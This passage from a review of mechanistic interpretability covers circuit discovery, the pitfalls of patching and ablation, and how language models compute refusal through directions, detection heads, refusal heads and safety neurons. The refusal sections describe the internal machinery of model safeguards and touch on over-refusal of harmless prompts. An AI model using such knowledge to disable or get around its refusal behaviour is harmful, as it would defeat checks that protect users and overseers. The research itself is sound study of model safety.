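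The paper left open how the model computes the direction and how it turns the direction into words. It also left open what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* divides the process into three stages. Early layers work out whether to refuse, middle layers write the result along the direction, and later layers read it and produce the refusal. Only the middle stage had much evidence behind it. (On the last stage, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that circuits with about 10% of a model's edges can account for the effect of an added refusal vector.)

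*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* itself investigates the first stage, using the same idea as attribution patching. In Gemma-2-2B, the metric is the strength of the refusal direction $d$ at layer 15 and the last token. Each feature $j$ of a sparse autoencoder at layer 5 has a direction $v_j$, and its score is

$$v_j^\top\, \frac{\partial\,(d^\top h_{15})}{\partial h_5},$$

summed over the tokens of the prompt. A high score means that a little more of the feature should strengthen the refusal direction. On "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which the model normally answers, the top features concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. Adding any of these made the model refuse, and its stated reasons matched the feature. The experiment used three handwritten prompts and an arbitrarily chosen early layer. It identifies causes of the direction, but not the components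 between layers 5 and 15 that connect them to it.

### From detection heads to refusal heads

By 2026 several groups had returned to studying components. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, describe a chain with three kinds of component in six models. They started from 51 pairs of prompts in which one request is harmful and the other is not, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a model.

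*Harmful detection heads* attend more to the differing word when it is harmful. Their score is

$$D = \mathbb{E}\bigg[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big(A_t(x_{\text{harm}}) - A_t(x_{\text{neut}})\big)\bigg],$$

where $T$ is the set of positions at which the prompts differ and $A_t$ is the head's attention from the last token to position $t$.

*Refusal heads* are attention heads that write along a refusal direction while the model is answering. Chu and colleagues computed this direction at each layer by averaging the residual stream over the generated tokens, then subtracting the average for the helpful answer from the average for the refusal. *Safety neurons* are MLP neurons that write along the same direction.

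The first score therefore measures which tokens a head attends to, and the other two measure what a component writes. A head could attend to "bomb" and copy nothing useful from it, so Chu and colleagues also measured how much the detection heads write along the refusal direction. In Qwen3-4B the figure was 0.28 on harmful prompts, 0.08 on harmless prompts worded to look harmful, and 0.02 on maths problems. The heads evidently respond to something closer to harm than to difficulty or alarming vocabulary.

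Next they zero-ablated the detection heads, up to 5% of all heads, and measured how strongly the refusal heads still wrote along the direction. Ablating the detection heads weakened this output much more than ablating the same number of random heads, and ablating safety neurons weakened it even more.

Finally, they swapped the detection heads' outputs between the two prompts in each pair. The table shows what share of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution each swap explained.

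| | Llama 2 | Mistral | Guanaco | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward: neutral output into the harmful run | 30.3% | 34.6% | 31.1% | 31.3% | 19.5% | 0.7% |
| Backward: harmful output into the neutral run | 65.5% | 70.6% | 39.4% | 51.5% | 59.8% | 18.2% |

The forward swap is a noising test, and the backward swap is a denoising test. In five models, the detection heads can produce a large part of the refusal heads' signal, but most of that signal remains without them. One would expect this pattern from parallel routes, and it resembles the result for the six heads in Llama-2.

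Llama 3 is an exception, and Chu and colleagues suggest that its pathway is more diffuse or partly bypasses these heads. The gap between its harmful and neutral runs was also much smaller than in the other models, which makes the percentages less reliable. Yet Llama 3 responded safely to all the plain harmful prompts, so it must have a pathway from request to refusal that this experiment did not capture.

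### A path or only a dependence?

Chu and colleagues argue that the swap rules out a shared upstream cause, in which the detection heads and the refusal heads respond separately to the same earlier signal. They are right, because the swap leaves everything before the detection heads unchanged. In five of the six models, the refusal heads depend on the detection heads' output.

The claim of a path is stronger because it specifies the route. The proposed route runs from detection heads through safety neurons to refusal heads, but the swap doesn't test the middle step. Chu and colleagues describe the swap as holding all other computation fixed. If that included the safety neurons, the percentages measure an effect that bypasses them, whereas if the neurons could respond, the percentages measure the total effect through every route. In either case, the swap doesn't show that the signal passes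 through the neurons. The neuron ablation doesn't show this either, because the refusal heads could depend on the detection heads and the neurons independently.

One could test the middle step by running the backward swap twice, once with the safety neurons free to respond and once with them frozen at their neutral values, as in path patching. If freezing them removed most of the rise in the refusal heads' contribution, most of the effect would depend on the neurons. If freezing them made no difference, they would not be on the path.

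Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, ran a test of this kind on whole layers. Their measure of refusal compares two sets of words. They convert the residual stream $h$ at any point into logits $z$, as if it were the final layer, and compute

$$\log\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ contains words typical of refusals and $\mathcal{C}$ words typical of compliance. Patching attention outputs in earlier layers shifted this score at the end of the model. Restoring the later MLP outputs to their unpatched values removed part of the shift, and substantially more of it than restoring comparable attention outputs did. The effect of early attention therefore does run partly through later MLPs. This is better evidence of a path than the swap alone, though it doesn't identify individual heads or neurons, so it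 can't confirm the specific chain that Chu and colleagues propose.

Weng and colleagues also compared 18 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Probes could already detect harmfulness in the raw models and did not systematically improve afterwards. But in all 18 pairs, post-training increased how much more strongly the MLPs favoured refusal words on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23% of this difference before post-training and 64% after. This fits the suggestion in the 2024 footnote that fine-tuning mainly adjusts what is already in the model.

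### How few components write the direction?

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, started from the difference-of-means direction at the layer where intervening on it had the largest effect. They then looked for a small set of upstream components, each the whole attention or MLP part of a layer, that could reproduce that effect. They intervened on the direction only in the outputs of the chosen components, and dropped components one at a time until removing any more would have weakened the effect too much.

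| Model | Attention parts kept | MLP parts kept | Share of upstream components | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 8 | 48% | 88% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 2 | 9 | 38% | 97% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 2 | 8 | 29% | 101% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 7 | 28% | 91% |

Intervening only on the excluded components had almost no effect in Gemma (1.6%) and Phi (3.3%), but had some effect in Mistral (17.8%) and more in Qwen (34.6%). Mistral and Qwen evidently have more redundancy. Because the search is greedy, other sets of components might work as well, but a core of 8 to 12 components remained when Siu and colleagues broke ties at random.

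Using the projection sum, Siu and colleagues found that the kept components, though sufficient, supply only 50–63% of the direction. The rest comes from the many components they had dropped. The kept set may be sufficient because of a threshold, where losing about half of the direction is already enough to change the behaviour. In the same sum, attention makes the largest individual contributions, while the MLPs' contributions are smaller and more spread out. In Qwen, the MLPs in layers 12 and 14 write against the direction.

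This seems to conflict with Weng and colleagues' finding that MLPs do most of the refusal writing. But Siu and colleagues measured what builds the direction by the middle of the network, while Weng and colleagues measured what favours refusal words, much of which happens near the end. Both could be right if attention supplies most of the signal and later MLPs turn it into words.

Siu and colleagues' second claim about sparsity is less convincing. They found that about half of the residual stream's coordinates hold 95% of the direction's squared length, and that using only those coordinates keeps most of the effect. They take this as a sign that the direction is partly aligned with the coordinate axes. But a random direction with normally distributed coordinates would have 95% of its squared length in about 55% of them, close to the 51–54% found in the four models. As a control, they rotated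 the direction at random and found that it stopped working, but a random direction should fail however many coordinates it uses.

Whether 28–48% counts as sparse also depends on the unit, because each attention part contains many heads. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) ranked individual heads and concluded that writing onto the refusal direction is distributed. The top ten heads accounted for 45% of its measure of refusal-specific writing, and reaching 80% took 67 heads. MLPs supplied 38% of everything written onto the direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) studied harmless prompts that a model wrongly refuses, and patched in one head's output at a time from prompts that the model answers. Even the best heads changed the decision in only 3 of 49 cases. This is good evidence against a single decisive head but weak evidence against a circuit,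 because patching one head at a time would miss heads that can substitute for one another.

Groups of heads do have measurable effects. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looked for heads that write a direction shared by refusals about missing knowledge and refusals about safety. In three models, ablating the top five heads weakened the direction more than ablating random heads did, and patching the top five into control prompts strengthened it. According to the paper, this does not establish a complete causal circuit.

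### Several directions, one control

All this work assumes that there is one direction to explain. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* instead reports several independent refusal directions and multi-dimensional cones of them. It also notes that two orthogonal directions need not be independent when one intervenes on them, since later layers can mix them.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal. These included refusals of harmful requests, questions that leave out necessary information, tasks the model can't do and questions that treat it as a person. Some directions were nearly the same, such as those for hate speech and help with crimes (cosine similarity 0.92), while others were unrelated, such as those for incomplete requests and mistaken refusals of safe requests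 (−0.06).

Yet adding any of the directions had much the same effect in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. As the strength increased, the models refused more harmful prompts but also more harmless ones, and this trade-off was similar across directions. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal. For instance, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while some others produced moral objections.

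Part of this similarity probably comes from using large interventions. At a high strength, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse every harmful prompt and 97% of harmless ones, and refusal rates that high leave little room for directions to differ. Several of the directions unrelated to safety also took effect more gradually.

Joad and colleagues found a more likely reason for the rest of the similarity when they broke the activations into sparse-autoencoder features. A small group of features was active across many kinds of refusal, alongside a long tail of features specific to a topic or style. Circuits for different kinds of refusal might therefore share their later components but differ in the ones that recognise the request.

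## 2023–2026: How patching results can mislead

Most of the evidence about sentiment, truth and refusal comes from patching or ablating part of a model and measuring the output. Even a correctly run experiment of this kind can mislead, because the patch may work through a route the model does not normally use, or other components may mask a real effect.

### Patching a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can change a model's answer even when the model does not use that direction.

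Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates. The first differs between prompts A and B, but nothing later in the model reads it, so it is causally disconnected. The second would change the output, but it has the same value on both prompts, so it is dormant. Let

$$h_A = (1, 0), \qquad h_B = (-1, 0), \qquad \text{output} = 3 \times \text{second coordinate},$$

which makes the output 0 on both prompts. Now patch from A into B along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The strengths along $v$ are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, a difference of $\sqrt2$, so the patched activation is

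$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0, 1),$$

and the output jumps to 3. Neither prompt ever produces a second coordinate of 1. The patch measured a difference along the disconnected coordinate and used it to move the activation along the dormant one. Patching either coordinate alone would do nothing, and neither would replacing the whole activation with $h_A$.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) could easily find such a combination, because it adjusts a direction until the answer changes. MLPs have many directions it could combine. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later.

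Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the indirect-object task. They used DAS to look for the name-position signal at the last token in layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and most of the name movers, and patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. To test each direction, they split it into two parts,

$$v = v_{\text{null}} + v_{\text{row}}, \qquad W_{\text{out}}\,v_{\text{null}} = 0,$$

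where $W_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix through which the neurons write to the stream, and then patched along $v_{\text{row}}$ alone. If the model really uses $v$, most of the effect should remain.

| Patched in layer 8 | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
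| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The residual-stream direction passed the test, but the MLP direction failed it. Replacing the entire MLP activation slightly helped the model (first row), yet patching one direction within it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Another possible explanation is that the MLP contains two signals about name position that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their results suggest that similar directions exist in every MLP between two components that communicate.

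The same mechanism may explain why small edits to an MLP's weights can change a fact in a language model even when other evidence suggests that the fact is not stored there. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so the edit may also work by activating a dormant pathway.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "illusion". Part of their case concerns a toy network from the original paper. On input $x$, its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$ and its output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so it outputs $x$, and only the third unit carries the signal to the output. Patching that unit from input 5 into input 1 changes the output to 5. Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ instead gives hidden values of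 $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is again $2\times2 + 1 = 5$, even though this patch leaves the third unit unchanged.

Wu and colleagues applied the splitting test to the third unit. With the disconnected part removed, the output was only 1.8, so the direction that Makelov and colleagues had called faithful fails the test. But this result depends on scaling. Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction from length 1 to 0.45, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it. Rescaling it to unit length, as in ordinary directional patching, gives an output of 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled (2.6 when not), because a network with a single output has only one direction left once the disconnected part is removed. The toy network is therefore a poor place to judge the test.

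They are right more generally that a direction can have a large disconnected part and still carry information the model uses, because activations naturally vary along directions that later components ignore. This weakens the splitting test, but it doesn't explain why patching the whole MLP had no comparable effect.

Wu and colleagues also argue that reversing 4% of answers amounts to finding nothing, compared with about 70% for the residual stream in their replication. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. A normal logit difference of about 3.5 gives odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% fall in that difference would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1. Three components with that effect would together change the answer. The objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts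 and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting on many examples and testing on others.

Researchers disagree partly because they want explanations for different purposes. A direction that reliably changes the answer is useful for predicting and controlling the model, however it works. Someone tracing a circuit also needs to know how the direction works, because if it acts through a dormant pathway in the layer 8 MLP, the patching result would lead them to a component that normally contributes almost nothing to the task.

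### Self-repair

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference. When we ablate it, a later head that normally adds 0.5 starts adding 2.5. The logit difference falls by 1 instead of 3, so the later head has repaired two-thirds of the damage:

$$\text{share repaired} = 1 - \frac{\text{total effect}}{\text{direct effect}} = 1 - \frac{1}{3}.$$

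When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup name movers took over. McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. Layer normalisation can produce some compensation even without a backup. If ablation shortens the residual stream vector, dividing by the smaller length enlarges every remaining contribution.

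Path patching from a head to the logits freezes the other heads, so they can't compensate. In the example, it would measure the direct effect, 3, while ordinary ablation would measure 1. Comparing the two shows how much the rest of the model compensated. Another check is to ablate several components together.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of cutting three connections in GPT-2 small: from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. Cutting any one of them left accuracy on the indirect-object task at 99.8% or higher. Cutting any two reduced it to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model usually preferred the wrong name.

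The three edges form a chain, so this does not look like simple backup. Cutting one edge already breaks the chain, and cutting a second should do no further harm along that route. The extra damage must involve the edges' other effects. For instance, the first MLP feeds many components besides head 10.7. The experiment shows that testing edges one at a time can miss very large joint effects, but it does not explain what causes this one.

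Some groups of components do not compensate for one another. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) zero-ablated all 4,096 subsets of 12 MLP neurons in Qwen3-0.6B on questions about capital cities. The effect of a subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects (the slope was 1.00), so these neurons did not compensate for one another, although components outside the group might have compensated for them.

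### OR gates and AND gates

Compensation requires a component to change its behaviour after an ablation, but redundancy can hide a component even without such a change. If an output is A OR B, removing A has no effect while B remains. Denoising finds both inputs, because restoring either one in a corrupted run restores the output. For A AND B, as in the "Nobel Peace" example, removing either input disrupts the output, but restoring only one does not recover it.

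*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed these cases and a third, the ADDER gate, which sums its inputs.

| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | No change, so it finds neither | Restores the output, so it finds both |
| A AND B | Breaks the output, so it finds both | No change, so it finds neither |
| A + B | Removes part of the output, so it finds both | Restores part of the output, so it finds both |

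The table assumes we test each input separately. With noising, ACDC still keeps one input of an OR gate because its deletions are permanent, but EAP misses both inputs because it estimates every edge's effect on the undamaged model. Syed and colleagues suggest discarding most edges with EAP before running ACDC, but this would remove both edges of a perfect OR gate before ACDC began.

These gates also explain why a small faithful circuit can be incomplete. Chen, Yang and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour, a simpler criterion than Wang and colleagues' comparison over subsets. The smallest faithful circuit includes every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge from each OR gate, whereas the smallest complete circuit includes every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one from each AND gate. Either edge of a two-input OR gate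 will do for faithfulness, so a model with ten such gates would have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally small faithful circuits.

Their remedy is to search with both noising and denoising. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. In GPT-2 small, they checked these labels by removing one or two edges leading to the same component. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing both. For OR gates, removing one did little damage, and for ADDER gates, removing both did much more than removing one. The check is partly circular because the labels also came from patching edges, but removing edges in pairs was new.

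The combined search found circuits that were about as faithful as noising circuits with the same number of edges, but more complete. They also varied less between runs. On the indirect-object task, two 1,000-edge circuits that ACDC found by noising differed by about 22 more edges, on average, than two found with the combined search. In the circuits that ACDC found, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

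The gate labels are less reliable than their definitions imply. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges, so Chen, Yang and colleagues keep the two circuits about the same size. The proportion of each gate type also depends on the search method. ACDC gave nearly equal numbers of the three types, while a method that trains a mask over the edges gave mostly ADDER edges. Real components can also fall between types.

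Yavuz found OR-like redundancy among neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models were tested on two-step questions, such as one that led from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a question about the first step alone. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did.

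Only a few of those neurons were needed to change the answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that did so had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also greatly weakened the model's preference for the right answer, so some of the effect is unrelated to the intermediate answer.

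### The choice of ablation and metric

An ablation result depends on what replaces the original activation. In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, setting the 12 neurons to zero lowered the logit difference by 27%, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect, which would usually count as good evidence that the 12 neurons matter to the answer. But replacing their activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activation on every question, about 2.5 with a typical deviation of 0.12. Zero ablation had removed a constant the model relied on, not information about a particular city.

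The choice of replacement activations also affects which circuit a search returns. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran ACDC on the indirect-object task at a single threshold. The circuits averaged 353 edges with activations from corrupted prompts and 2,195 with zeros. Changing only the order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer also changed the circuits. Across those runs, 608 different edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 174 appeared in all of them.

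*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examined how ablation choices affect faithfulness scores. According to Mahale's summary in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), it concluded that the scores are highly sensitive to apparently minor changes in the ablation, so a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. A score therefore means little unless researchers also report how they ablated everything outside the circuit.

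Patching results can depend on whether researchers preserve only a circuit's edges or whole components. Strictly, a circuit made of edges should keep only those edges, but many researchers keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in Pythia models and found that the looser one raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In such cases, most of the circuit's apparent success comes from edges that the circuit search had rejected.

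The metric can also hide partial contributions. Wu and colleagues used DAS to look for the name-position signal in individual heads of layer 8, and counted how often patching a head changed the answer as expected. Every head scored 0%, including the two S-inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10. Together, those two scored less than 20%. This count misses contributions too small to reverse an answer on their own. The logit difference would register them, but it can also make a tiny change look large. If the model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers it to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by half.

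Mahale measured the combined effect of these choices by searching for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published code. The settings covered the search method, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, threshold, wording and random sample. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit that met the threshold, and the failure rate ranged from 0.3% to 78% depending on the metric. Among the 7,561 that produced one, the most common description placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different descriptions 73% of the time, which fell to 59% when the metric was fixed. Part of this disagreement was about circuit size. When size was held fixed and left out of the description, they disagreed about the layers 27% of the time.

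### Many circuits for one behaviour

Better measurement would not guarantee a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They then ran each subnetwork with the rest of the network removed and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly.

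For each perfect circuit, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit and more than 45,000 in total. Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit did not produce a unique explanation either. They tested two algorithms for XOR using the methods of causal abstraction and found 159 perfect matches between algorithm and network, some for each algorithm. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

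XOR has only four possible pairs of inputs, so it is an easy test for an explanation to pass. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though not to one, so testing more complex behaviour may rule some out. A network trained to recognise handwritten digits still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes this problem to overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same result. More data won't distinguish between such causes, but more targeted interventions might. The paper also recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. If the method finds an equally good explanation there, the original finding is weak evidence of what the model learned.

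Chen, Jin and colleagues trained a mask over GPT-2 small's edges to find a circuit for the indirect-object task, then looked for an alternative circuit by repeating the search with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, with only 96 in common (4.1% of their combined edges). Each achieved 100% accuracy with every other edge set to zero. Across 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, 20 edges did, so most of the variation arises even when nothing discourages overlap.

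They conclude that the alternatives are all active in the normal model. The experiments don't fully establish this, since a search that tunes a mask for accuracy might assemble a working subnetwork that doesn't play that role in the full model. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy was 46%, even though about 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. If the second circuit were an independent alternative, the model should have kept working. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are essential to both, or active edges outside the second circuit interfere with it.

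### Are the different circuits interchangeable?

Two circuits with different edges might still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. They ran ACDC separately on groups of words ranging from common to rare, which gave 75 circuits.

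The circuits looked somewhat specialised, but the edges that seemed specific to one frequency group did not appear to do anything special for rare or common words. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same group shared 38.5% of their combined edges, and two from different groups shared 36.6%. Adding the seemingly group-specific edges to the shared core helped on the other groups 81–97% as much as on their own. Swapping internal activations between groups showed that these were interchangeable too.

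To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. This time the tests showed that the circuits worked differently. Transfer between the word groups was imperfect, however. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits from common words scored 72% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits, which probably explains the difference.

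Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-2 small. Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% of their edges or fewer, and two circuits agreed on whether they got a given prompt right 60% of the time. That is about what one would expect by chance from their overall accuracies. Cohen's kappa corrects for such agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}.$$

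The agreement score was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

The two studies differ in three ways that can explain the conflict:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | The words in the prompt | The search method and its settings |
| Quality of the circuits | At least 80% of the model's accuracy, except in the smallest model | From near chance to about 95% accuracy |
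| Test of sameness | Whether a circuit works on another group's prompts | Whether two circuits succeed on the same prompts |

A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest were right about half the time. Two circuits this inaccurate can fail on different prompts without using different mechanisms. Kappa also stayed near zero for the large, accurate circuits, but those made few errors, and a few errors on different prompts are weak evidence of different mechanisms. Two circuits could pass the transfer test at 90% accuracy and still have a kappa near zero.

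Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore provide the better evidence about mechanisms, at least for circuits that one method finds on a simple copying task. They did not examine individual token positions or features within a component, where specialisation could still exist. Mahale's results matter more to someone reading a published circuit, because another researcher with equally reasonable settings might have reported a very different one.

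### Circuits that fail on another version of the task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made larger changes than varying word frequency, such as rewriting active sentences as passive, adding a third person to the indirect-object task, or replacing names with single letters. They found a circuit for each version with EAP-IG, a variant of EAP that averages gradients over several points, and tested each circuit on the other versions. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful on the other version than that version's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

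Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of task versions, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. One task lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In the sequence-copying task, circuits transferred in both directions for every pair, which fits the Pythia results.

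The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the best evidence of different mechanisms, because a one-way failure could mean only that one version requires everything the other requires and more. Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

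Faithfulness on a mixed dataset can hide these differences. Rai and colleagues combined equal numbers of addition problems and box-task examples and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was at least as faithful on each task as that task's own circuit, though each separate circuit hardly worked on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for boxes, and 2% in neither. It was mostly two circuits joined together, but researchers could not have learned this from its faithfulness scores. The same could happen within a dataset that researchers regard as a single task.

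Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts before searching for circuits. They compute edge scores for each prompt separately, cluster prompts with similar scores and find a circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses to test by transfer. This is sensible because gradient-based scores for a single prompt can be noisy.

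## 2024–2026: Circuits built from learned features

Circuits for two different tasks can share an edge even if the components it connects do different things on each task. Attention heads, MLP layers and single neurons usually have many functions. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated inputs polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

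*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposed building circuits from directions instead. Researchers had found directions such as those for sentiment and refusal by first choosing a concept and then looking for its direction. A method has to learn directions without labels if it is to find steps in a model's computation that nobody had thought of.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

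A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a model's activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a learned direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given token. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training penalises large errors and large total feature activation. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M with 64 times as many features as activation dimensions, and the errors still accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

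An SAE trained on an MLP's output describes that output but not how the MLP computed it. A transcoder instead predicts the MLP's output from its input. Each of its features therefore has one direction for reading the input and another for writing to the output, so researchers can trace a circuit through the MLP.

In an ordinary model nobody knows the true features, so it is hard to check whether SAEs or transcoders find them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only eight neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. The output of each layer is then a sum of eight known vectors. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer and compared each neuron's output vector with the closest learned direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. Even the transcoder's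 match was far from exact, although the researchers had given both methods the right number of features.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues treated SAE features and errors as nodes in the model's computation. They studied subject–verb agreement with pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", measuring the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Patching every feature separately from one prompt into the other would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients, as in attribution patching, but averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations. If a plural-noun feature has activation 0 on "The teacher" and 3 on "The teachers", and the average gradient is 0.5, its estimated effect is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. They kept nodes whose average effect exceeded a threshold, then ranked and filtered the edges between them with a similar approximation.

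On average across four kinds of sentence, circuits made of features needed fewer than 100 nodes to account for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison overstates the advantage of features, because some of the nodes are SAE errors, each a whole vector that can carry a lot of unexplained information. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream, the circuits did much worse. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because components in earlier layers mostly handle specific words.

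For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", they examined a circuit of 86 nodes by hand. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause, and the model uses them to carry information about the subject's number to the end of the clause. The algorithm is easy to understand, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so it doesn't account for most of the behaviour.

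The features were still specific enough to be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions, using training data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. Its accuracy on balanced data was 62%. A person then looked through the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task, which raised accuracy to 88.5%. Retraining the classifier without those features raised accuracy to 93%, the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

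### Attribution graphs

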